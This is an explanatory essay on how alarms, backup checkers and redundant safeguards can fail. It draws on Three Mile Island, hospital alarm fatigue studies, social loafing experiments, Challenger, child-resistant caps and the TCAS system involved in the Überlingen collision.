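More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation but called it "seriously deficient under accident conditions", because the operators could not suppress the unimportant alarms to see the others. The Commission found that Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, had recognised the problem of too many alarms during design but never solved it. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the company changed nothing.

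Other equipment made the alarms harder to interpret. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The alarm printer fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, which lost part of the record. The order of alarms is often a good clue to what broke first, but the crew could not get it from the printer when they needed it.

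It's less clear that the flood of alarms caused the meltdown. In September 1977, a relief valve also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had the same make of reactor. Operators there saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The Three Mile Island crew made the same mistake about the same reading, which suggests that training mattered more than the number of alarms. The alarms probably had more effect on how long that crew took to find the leak.

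The same control room also had the conditions for alarm fatigue. A shift supervisor testified to the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. An operator who always sees at least 52 lit alarms learns that a lit alarm usually means little, just as this crew had learned to ignore the hot drain pipe.

A lightning storm upset the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, and a long flood of alarms preceded the explosion some five hours later. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in roughly the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is about one every two seconds, too fast for anyone to read each alarm, work out what it means and act on it.

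HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, much as the light at Three Mile Island had misled the crew. The screens gave no overview of the process. Someone had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and the staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A shutdown would have been the simplest protection, because operators wouldn't have needed to work out which of 275 alarms mattered.

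After Milford Haven, industry bodies set down how many alarms one operator can handle. The best known guides are publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) and standard 18.2 of the International Society of Automation (ISA). Both accidents were far outside what they treat as manageable:

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Normal running, very likely acceptable (both guides) | About 1 |
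| Normal running, the most an operator can manage (ISA 18.2) | About 2 |
| Just after a major upset, should be manageable (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than 10 |
| Just after a major upset, excessive (EEMUA 191) | More than 100 |
| Three Mile Island, the first minutes | More than 100 |
| Milford Haven, the last minutes | About 257 |

These limits are rules of thumb, but arithmetic supports them. A lone operator who gets ten alarms in ten minutes has one minute for each, which is enough to close a valve but not to work out why two gauges disagree.

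Better detectors would not have helped either crew much. When a pump stops, the flow falls, a level changes and a temperature rises, and each of these correctly sets off its own alarm. A designer may have a good reason for each alarm considered alone, but the alarms become a problem when one fault sets off a hundred of them at once.

### How many alarms hospitals produce

Intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level crosses a set limit, or when software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of the University of California, San Francisco throughout March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month.

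The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Each bed therefore averaged about one audible alarm every eight minutes. That rate is higher than the industrial guides recommend for an operator in charge of a whole plant, and an intensive care nurse often has two patients.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of the six heart rhythm types that the hospital thought important enough to make audible. They checked each alarm for a second sign of trouble, so an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the pressure in the arteries had not dropped. They judged 88.8 percent to be false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment.

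The false alarms had several causes. The software could misread a weak signal from some of the electrical leads on a patient's chest even when another lead showed a good heartbeat. Movement, even brushing one's teeth, could also trigger a false alarm. The hospital had also changed some of the manufacturer's settings. It lowered the alarm for short runs of abnormal beats from the most urgent kind to a single beep, but raised the one for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that some patients have all the time, from a silent message to a beep.

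If the heart signal stayed too noisy for too long, the monitor stopped checking for abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones, and sounded a foghorn tone to alert the staff.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue* is strong evidence that alarms are many and mostly false. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of newborns in Kenya, counted 565,413 alarms, 87 percent of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Despite their titles, neither study measured how nurses responded to the alarms.

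### Do useless alarms slow nurses down?

The best direct test comes from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues put up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They called an alarm *actionable* if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation.

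Only 12.9 percent of alarms in intensive care and 1.0 percent on the ward met that standard. Inaccuracy explains only part of this, since about three quarters of the intensive care alarms were correct. Heart rate alarms there were correct 95 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of them needed action. A more accurate sensor would hardly have helped, because the problem was the limits the staff had set.

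The researchers then timed how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in when an alarm went off with no clinician present. They counted only alarms that could in principle be critical, and sorted them by how many useless alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours:

| Unit | Useless alarms in the previous two hours | Half answered within | 90 percent answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
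| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the typical response became ten times slower. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The top groups included only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, though the overall trend was statistically significant in both places.

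This pattern fits alarm fatigue, but it could have other causes, as Bonafide and colleagues said. They had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how sick the children were. They compared each nurse with herself, so the pattern isn't simply due to slower nurses having patients with more alarms. But a nurse who is busy with another child can't reattach a loose sensor, so its alarm keeps sounding. In that case, the slow response causes the useless alarms rather than resulting from them.

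The same group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a ward for 551 hours, which allowed them to adjust for several factors at once. Becker's Hospital Review reports 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, and an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes. According to the hospital's own summary, CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses responded faster when they had only one patient, when no family was at the bedside, when they had already responded to an alarm from the same child, and when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm. The summary does not list the number of useless alarms they had recently heard among these factors.

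Two of the listed factors might still be signs of alarm fatigue. Nurses responded a little more slowly with each hour of a shift, and those with less than a year's experience responded faster than the rest. Long exposure to useless alarms would explain both findings, but ordinary tiredness would also explain the first, and better judgment among experienced nurses would explain the second.

The most reassuring result is that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Bonafide took this to mean that they were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. The equipment gave them little help, at least in the earlier study, where the text message to a nurse's phone contained only a room number and the word "monitor", so they must have relied on what they knew about the child. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) also found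 that nurses used clinical details and context to decide how to respond.

But 50 alarms are too few to show whether nurses reliably respond promptly. Even if they had answered all 50 promptly, the true share they miss could be as high as 6 percent. The average response time can also be short even if one response was very slow.

Workload may explain as much as fatigue does. The filmed children produced about 21 alarms an hour each. A nurse with three such patients who spent one minute on each alarm would need 64 minutes every hour. She has to leave some alarms, and it's sensible to leave the ones that are probably false, but on film that choice looks the same as desensitisation.

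Laboratory experiments are better evidence that false alarms themselves change behaviour, because the experimenter controls how many false alarms people get. Bonafide and colleagues cite two from 1995 and report that people who get many false alarms quickly learn to ignore alarms or answer them more slowly. One of the two describes *probability matching*, in which people answer roughly the share of alarms they expect to be real. A ward nurse who did this would answer one alarm in a hundred. The Philadelphia nurses did far better, presumably because they knew their patients, which laboratory volunteers with only the alarm to go on could not.

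More recent work has added little on the causal question. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 articles and concluded that alarms harm nurses' health and work. In one of the articles, 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. But the researchers included studies regardless of quality, and much of the evidence is nurses' self-reports, which are more reliable for symptoms such as headaches than for how quickly nurses reached a patient.

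A 2025 survey, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, asked 70 nurses at a German hospital about their alarm fatigue. Levels did not differ significantly between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If exposure to alarms were the main cause, we would expect some difference, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate one. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how strongly the number of alarms drives it.

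So useless alarms probably slow nurses' responses to alarms in general, but it is much less certain that they slow responses to the few alarms that matter.

### Deaths

Some patients have died after staff missed an alarm. In a 2010 case, a patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before his heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, as Drew and colleagues recount.

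In a 2013 alert, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 serious alarm-related events that hospitals had reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died. The Joint Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. Hospitals report these events voluntarily, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

The deaths "related to alarms" involved several different failures, and some had little to do with nurses responding slowly. Bråberg and colleagues describe a patient who died after somebody turned off his alarms following surgery and did not turn them back on, and nobody noticed that he was struggling to breathe. Too many false alarms may well be why people turn alarms off, which leaves nurses with no alert to respond to, even late.

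Like any list of accidents, the count doesn't measure total risk, because it leaves out the patients whom an alarm saved. It would be more useful to compare the same monitors with many alarms and with fewer.

### What happened when hospitals cut the alarms

Hospitals can remove many alarms cheaply. Boston Medical Center widened the heart rate limits on the monitors in its cardiac wards and re-ranked the remaining alarms so that staff had to clear each one in person instead of waiting for it to stop. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, and the hospital reported no resulting harm to patients.

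A short delay before the alarm sounds can do nearly as much. In the Kenyan unit, a delay of just over 30 seconds would have silenced about 490,000 of the 565,000 alarms. The other 75,000 or so would have come half a minute late, which hardly matters for a slow decline but could matter a great deal for a baby who has stopped breathing. A delay would also hide a series of brief drops in oxygen, which may itself be a warning. So it makes sense to delay some kinds of alarm but not the most urgent ones.

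Drew and colleagues recommended changes that should lose even less. A monitor could check every available lead before reporting that a heart had stopped, which is a mild form of requiring two detectors to agree. It could also report atrial fibrillation only when the arrhythmia starts or ends.

Training helps somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that the share of alarms intensive care nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9 to 46.93 percent after they received a manual on managing alarms. An effective response meant checking the alarm and either dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. Nurses still responded ineffectively to more than half the alarms, for example by delaying or pressing the silence button. Bråberg and colleagues also cite work by Bi and colleagues, in which both false alarms and alarm fatigue fell after nurses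 were taught to adjust the alarm limits for each patient.

Reports of "no harm" from these projects are encouraging but weak evidence. Alarm-related deaths are so rare that a single hospital would probably see none in a year whether its new settings were safe or not. Actionable alarms are a better measure because they are much more common. The Philadelphia ward had about one for every 11 hours of filming. If nurses under the new settings answered 300 actionable alarms without missing one, and the monitors sounded for every real emergency, the hospital could be fairly confident that nurses miss fewer than 1 percent of actionable alarms. That would take about 3,300 hours of video, six times as much as the Philadelphia group recorded.

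## Do people grow careless when they have a backup?

A nurse who stops answering alarms has learned that most of them are false. People may also take less care simply because they know that somebody or something else will catch their mistakes. Sagan's social shirking (taking less care) and overcompensation (taking more risks) both work this way. They appear in the general test above as q′ and b.

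Researchers have found that a second checker often adds much less safety than expected from redundancy calculations, and sometimes no measurable safety. But there are few good examples of a backup making people so careless that total risk rose.

### Why an extra checker might do harm

In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) modelled a team that guards a system against errors. Any member can catch an error alone, but if they all miss it, the system crashes and every member is punished. Checking takes effort, and a member's effort only matters if all the others miss the error. Each new member makes that less likely, so everybody takes a little less care, which economists call free riding.

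Suppose a check is all or nothing, and the effort of checking is a tenth as bad for the checker as letting an error through. Someone working alone always checks, and is therefore safer than any team in this example. With two people who behave alike, each skips the check 10 percent of the time, because at that rate skipping and checking are equally attractive, and both skip it 1 percent of the time. With three people, each skips it 32 percent of the time and all three skip it 3 percent of the time. With ten, all of them skip it nearly 8 percent of the time. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

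Most checking is a matter of degree, though, and then the outcome depends on how the cost of care rises. If m is the chance that a member misses an error and c(m) is the cost of keeping it that low, Cheng's result is that an extra member makes a crash less likely only if

m × c″(m) / |c′(m)| > 1

Extra checkers help if each further halving of a checker's miss rate takes more effort than the last. This is probably the usual case in inspection work, where the last few faults are the hardest to find. If every halving takes the same effort, two checkers share the work that one would have done, and the risk of a crash stays the same. Quick duties that anyone could do, such as reporting a strange noise, are closer to the volunteer's dilemma.

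### How many guards?

Sagan illustrated shirking with an example in which a guard working alone has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each added colleague lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Two guards then give the best protection, and six give none because each guard's chance has fallen to zero.

Bunn replied that this result depends heavily on subtracting the 15 points. He tried three other assumptions. In two of them, each added guard leaves the others with 85 or 95 percent of their previous effectiveness. In the last, a lone guard is nearly helpless, and each guard becomes more effective as the force grows to ten. The table gives the chance that the force stops an attack, calculated from these assumptions:

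| Effect of each added guard on the others | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 83% | 56% | 0% |
| Keep 85 percent of their effectiveness | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| Keep 95 percent | 75% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Start at 10 percent and gain a fifth | 10% | 23% | 37% | 69% | 99.9% |

Bunn included the last row because guards at some American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack, since they would be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. He also doubted that a single percentage was the right measure, because a force that is already very good against three attackers may still need many more guards to stop ten.

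Bunn also gave Sagan some support. A plant that adds guards in a hurry may overwork the ones it has, cut background checks and training, or hold down pay. Interviews and other sources suggested that all three had happened at some plants after 2001, but there were no public data on how strong these effects were. Bunn concluded that Sagan had shown that guard numbers need careful thought, but not that more guards would bring no benefit. This seems right, and Sagan accepted that his argument went no further.

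Bunn suggested getting the missing data from the mock attacks that American plants already stage. The results would probably understate shirking, because the guards know when a test is happening.

Ghaffarzadegan used a computer simulation instead. His simulated force starts with eight guards when it needs ten, and managers keep hiring until security reaches its target. The results for Sagan's three mechanisms differed:

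| Mechanism | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Common-mode error (a guard who works for the attackers) | Supported: security rose at first, then fell as managers hired more guards than they could supervise |
| Social shirking | Partly supported: it wasted guards and made the insider problem worse, but did not lower security in the long run by itself |
| Overcompensation | Not supported as a cause of lower security by itself, but managers used up the safety margin by starting new risky projects |

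The shirking result follows from the numbers he chose. He assumed that each guard is only 70 percent as effective when the force is a fifth larger than it needs to be, and 55 percent as effective when it is twice as large. Twelve guards are then as effective as 8.4 fully alert ones, and 20 are as effective as 11. So managers can still reach the target if they hire enough people, but a manager who goes from ten guards to twelve and stops there weakens the force, which is exactly Sagan's problem. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it doesn't measure how much real guards shirk.

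### Experiments with two checkers

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have directly measured shirking, which they call *social loafing*. For *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Along with other work, they monitored an automatic system and could check each of its 144 decisions by opening two readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner was making the same checks.

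People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions, while those with a partner checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not a statistically significant improvement on one person working alone. If each partner had checked as many decisions as a person working alone, and independently of the other, the pair would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore eliminated about half of the pair's possible gain. It also increased during the session, as people with partners checked less and people working alone checked slightly more.

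The automatic system in that experiment never made a mistake. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek included some failures, and people with a partner found 25 percent fewer of them than people working alone. Even with the partners' results combined, a pair did no better than one person. Partners in another group, who were told to expect feedback on their individual performance, checked about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier experiment, also found that people loafed less when they expected individual feedback. So people seem to slacken mainly when nobody will know who did the checking.

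Loafing doesn't always appear. For *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), Cymek asked people to find the letter E in blurry images made to resemble mammograms. Only one image in ten contained a target. In her first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector in each pair didn't see what the first had marked, and neither searched less than people working alone. A lone inspector found 40 percent of the targets and a pair found 71 percent, slightly more than expected from two independent inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, though only about three in 320 images.

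In her second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks supposedly made by the first. The marks were perfect for three quarters of the session and then stopped, although nine targets remained. Second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with nearly 9 for first inspectors, but they were not significantly faster than people working alone. In the last quarter, pairs still found 67 percent of the targets, while a lone inspector found 36 percent.

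Cymek suspects that people loaf more when they have other work to do, as they did in the simulated chemical plant. Her experiments also differed in other ways, so this remains a guess.

The backup can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first. Its marks were correct until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five defects. People working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched for about as long and covered about as much of each board, so measuring only time or area would not have revealed the difference. The researchers think that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

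The robot was still well worth having. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a person who accepted its marks and found another 3.3 would have found 98 percent of them, compared with about 80 percent for people working alone. Less attentive searching roughly doubled the number of defects that both partners missed, from 0.8 to 1.7, but one person alone would have missed about 19.

These experiments gave each participant one partner and lasted a few hours at most. People may be more careless in large groups. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspected that they missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found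 it.

### Two nurses, one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before giving it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital, then compared what they saw with the patients' records. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses did one over 90 percent of the time. But only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the second nurse's answer, such as the dose the first had calculated.

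Where the rules required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with one, but the plausible range was from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Where checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when nurses chose to do it. Nurses may check better when they have a reason to, or those who choose to check may be more careful anyway.

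*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses discussed the step that was wrong and didn't notice the mistake. One possible explanation is that the second nurse followed the first one's reasoning instead of working out the answer herself.

Some evidence is more favourable to double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses for prescriptions that two people had checked. But it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, partly because most studies hadn't established whether the checks were independent.

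Blaming all of this on shirking would be unfair. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten these checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse, as well as a belief that the check is unnecessary. A second nurse who has just heard the wrong answer may also repeat it despite trying hard, and telling her to be more careful won't remove this shared cause of failure.

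### The break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, painted slogans on it and hammered on its wall. The Energy Department's inspector general reported on the break-in a month later.

Y-12 had fences, sensors, cameras and armed guards, and people had come to rely on some to make up for faults in others. A camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. The inspector general criticised the plant for relying too much on "compensatory measures", meaning temporary substitutes such as extra patrols, while equipment stayed broken. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. One contractor supplied the guards, and another ran the plant and maintained the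 security equipment.

The guards who heard the hammering are a good example of what Sagan feared. Any of them could have looked outside, but it was easy to assume that somebody had authorised the noise. The broken camera fits overcompensation better, because the patrols made the repair seem less urgent. But the long run of false alarms probably mattered as much as either of these, and the inspector general also found poor communication and incompetence. The break-in shows that several layers can fail together, but not that Y-12 had too many guards or that fewer would have stopped the activists.

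### Challenger's second seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were meant to seal. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned that the unusual cold might stiffen the rubber.

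Sagan's account, which Farnam Street reprints, concentrates on the second O-ring. Thiokol's four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the second ring would seal the joint if the first was slow. Another NASA official later said of the worst case, "we had faith in the secondary". Sagan calls this overcompensation, meaning that people accepted more dangerous conditions because they believed they had a backup. But both rings were made of the same rubber and got equally cold.

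The sociologist Diane Vaughan had given a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA had gradually come to treat damage to the rings as normal because flight after flight returned safely, a process she called the *normalization of deviance*. NASA's rules also required engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe, and that night they lacked the data. In her view, people followed the rules and did not knowingly take a reckless gamble. Sagan objected that this doesn't explain why nobody insisted on waiting until the afternoon, when the weather was expected to improve.

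The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had formally stopped counting the second ring as a backup in December 1982, because the joint could flex under pressure and open a gap that the ring might not fill. This complicates Sagan's account, although many people at NASA and Thiokol went on treating the ring as a backup. They relied on it, as Sagan says, but they had also grown used to living with a known defect, as Vaughan says. The two explanations are compatible, since faith in the second ring may be one reason why the damage to the first came to seem normal.

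Even if the second ring encouraged the launch, it may have made the shuttle safer overall. On a flight in April 1985, hot gas burned through the first ring in a different booster joint, and the second ring held. With only one ring in each joint, NASA might have been more cautious, or it might have lost a shuttle nine months earlier.

### Aspirin caps

Sagan wrote, for example, that laws requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles had increased child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. The claim comes from the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that the caps had made parents less careful. He found no clear drop in aspirin poisonings that he could credit to the caps. He also estimated that painkillers caused about 3,500 extra poisonings a year among children under five, on the theory that parents who had grown careless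 left other medicines lying around too.

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, later studied deaths and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 1996 study of oral prescription medicines, he estimated that child-resistant packaging had cut child deaths by about 45 percent, or roughly 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. In a 2002 study of aspirin, he estimated a reduction of about a third. He accounted for changes in medicine use and for the long decline in child deaths that began before the caps.

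Rodgers has stronger evidence on the most important question, whether the caps saved lives. He had many more years of data, and a death is a clearer outcome than a reported poisoning, which may be a child who swallowed one tablet. His agency was responsible for the packaging rules, so he had an interest in the result. But Viscusi's estimate has a larger weakness, because sales of other painkillers were growing fast in the 1970s and that alone would have led to more poisonings. Both men could be partly right if some parents became careless but the caps still stopped enough children from swallowing a fatal dose.

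Some of that carelessness may have come from inconvenience rather than overcompensation. Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three: people will defeat a safeguard that gets in their way, for example by propping open a locked door. An adult with a headache who leaves a stiff cap off the bottle is doing the same thing. An easier cap would help with that, but not with parents who trusted the cap too much.

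### Brakes, belts and helmets

The best-known field test of overcompensation took place in Munich in the 1980s, when a taxi company fitted anti-lock brakes to part of its fleet. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) reported that over three years, the taxis with the new brakes had no fewer accidents than the others. Observers riding as ordinary passengers in both kinds of taxi found that drivers with anti-lock brakes turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more conflicts with other traffic. This riskier driving seems to have offset the entire safety benefit of the brakes.

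Ordinary drivers gave up less of the safety benefit. Kahane and Dang (2009), of the American road safety agency, estimated that anti-lock brakes had reduced non-fatal crashes by 6 percent for cars and 8 percent for light trucks, but had hardly changed the number of fatal crashes. That may be because drivers took more risks, or because some steered off the road in emergencies now that their wheels no longer locked.

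The effect is weak or absent for other safeguards. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws, and found fewer deaths and no significant sign of more dangerous driving. This doesn't support the common claim, which Norman repeats, that people drive faster with seat belts. A 2019 review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, covered 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eighteen found no support for this, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

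Hedlund (2000) suggested why the results vary so much. People are more likely to take extra risks if they notice the safeguard, if it changes how the task feels or works, if they gain from the risk, and if they are free to take it. A taxi driver with better brakes meets all four conditions, since he feels the brakes at every stop and earns more by driving faster. A cyclist who puts on a helmet gains little by riding more dangerously. Managers who can raise output once a safety system is in place are more like the taxi driver, and an AI developer deciding whether a new filter makes a model safe to release may be too. Studies of seat belts and helmets may therefore understate the effect in organisations, the setting Sagan cared about most.

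### Smaller benefits or higher risk?

In the chemical plant experiments, having a partner reduced people's checking by about a quarter. If each person therefore catches a quarter fewer errors, and the two fail independently, a pair does better than one person working alone only when that person would catch less than 89 percent of errors. Two people who would each catch 60 percent alone catch 70 percent together, but two who would each catch 98 percent alone catch only 93 percent together.

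So shirking is most dangerous in jobs that one attentive person does almost perfectly, such as reading a dose from a label. It matters much less in hard searches, such as reading a mammogram, where two inattentive people may still find more abnormalities than one attentive person would. None of the experiments above found that a pair did significantly worse than one person, but few of them used a task as easy as reading a label.

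Overcompensation is harder to estimate, because it ranges from nothing measurable among most cyclists to cancelling the whole benefit among the Munich taxi drivers. It can cancel the benefit of a weak safeguard more easily than that of a strong one. If a safeguard prevents a tenth of accidents, people cancel its benefit by taking only 11 percent more risks, whereas they would have to take ten times as many if it prevented nine tenths.

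Both effects therefore usually reduce a safeguard's benefit and only occasionally reverse it. A reversal is most likely when the safeguard prevents few accidents, people profit from taking more risk, and the first checker was already very reliable.

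## Does the accident record bear out the pessimists?

Researchers have estimated the harm and benefit of two common safeguards, airliner collision-avoidance systems and car airbags. Both have contributed to deaths but almost certainly prevent many more. It is harder to tell whether the accident records of whole industries support Perrow and Sagan, because the worst accidents are rare and Perrow never said exactly how to measure complexity or how often to expect an accident.

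### Collisions prevented and collisions caused

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort when air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. It picks up the altitude that nearby aircraft report by radio. If one gets too close, TCAS first warns the pilots and then commands them to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

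A command can also cause a collision. Two aircraft might have passed safely a few hundred feet apart if an error in the altitude readings had not led TCAS to send one towards the other. Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, therefore measured the net effect with a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = (collisions TCAS fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without TCAS

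In their example, 100 collisions would happen without the system. TCAS prevents 90 of them but causes 2 new ones, so 12 still happen and the risk ratio is 12 percent. Their estimates for Europe were:

| Situation | Not prevented | Caused by TCAS | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two aircraft has TCAS, and everything works perfectly | 9.2% | 13.7% | 22.9% |
| Both have it, and everything works perfectly | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
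| All European traffic, real pilots, 63% of aircraft equipped | 25.4% | 4.5% | 29.9% |
| All European traffic, real pilots, 70% equipped | 19.6% | 4.6% | 24.2% |

In the first two rows, TCAS caused more than half of the remaining collisions. In the last two, most of the remaining risk came from collisions it failed to prevent, partly because pilots often did not follow its commands. Flight recordings showed that crews reacted to only 31 of 56 commands to change their flight path, and none of their responses was close to what the designers had assumed.

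Arino and colleagues had to simulate these encounters because real aircraft rarely come close enough to test the system. Their two teams' results differed by about half. They also had to assume how often aircraft would collide without TCAS, and chose three times in 100 million flying hours, a figure they said they would not wish to defend. This rate matters because TCAS causes some collisions in encounters that would otherwise have been safe. In safer airspace, it has fewer collisions to prevent but still causes about as many. Under a simple model they suggest, TCAS would still prevent more collisions than it caused unless European airspace were at least about 17 times safer than they assumed.

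EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, reached the same conclusion in *The European Experience in the Implementation of ACAS II* (2003), which puts the reduction in collision risk at a factor of at least three.

TCAS might not be acceptable if judged only by the harm it does. Even if everything worked perfectly, the first aircraft to carry it would face about four TCAS-induced collisions per billion flying hours, whereas regulators usually want any catastrophic failure to happen less than once per billion hours. Arino and colleagues thought this rate might be tolerable only because TCAS reduces the overall risk.

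### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany and on course to collide. About 43 seconds before the collision, a Swiss controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded them to climb and the 757's crew to descend.

The 757's crew obeyed TCAS at once. The Tupolev's crew were already descending and decided to continue. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, suggests that the controller may have confirmed their decision by repeating his order to descend. They also ignored a second TCAS command to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* records that all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the 757 died.

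The controller could not see TCAS commands on his screen, and the 757's crew told him about the ones they had received only 13 seconds before the collision. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had taken the main telephone system and part of the conflict warning system out of service. According to *2002 Uberlingen mid air collision*, the German investigators mainly blamed shortcomings in Swiss air traffic control and ambiguous procedures for using TCAS.

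Without TCAS, the two aircraft would probably have missed each other. The controller's order was late, but the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time their paths crossed, and the 757 would presumably have stayed level. By Arino and colleagues' definition, TCAS therefore caused this collision. But the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS, so it is just as fair to blame the lack of a clear rule about which instruction to follow.

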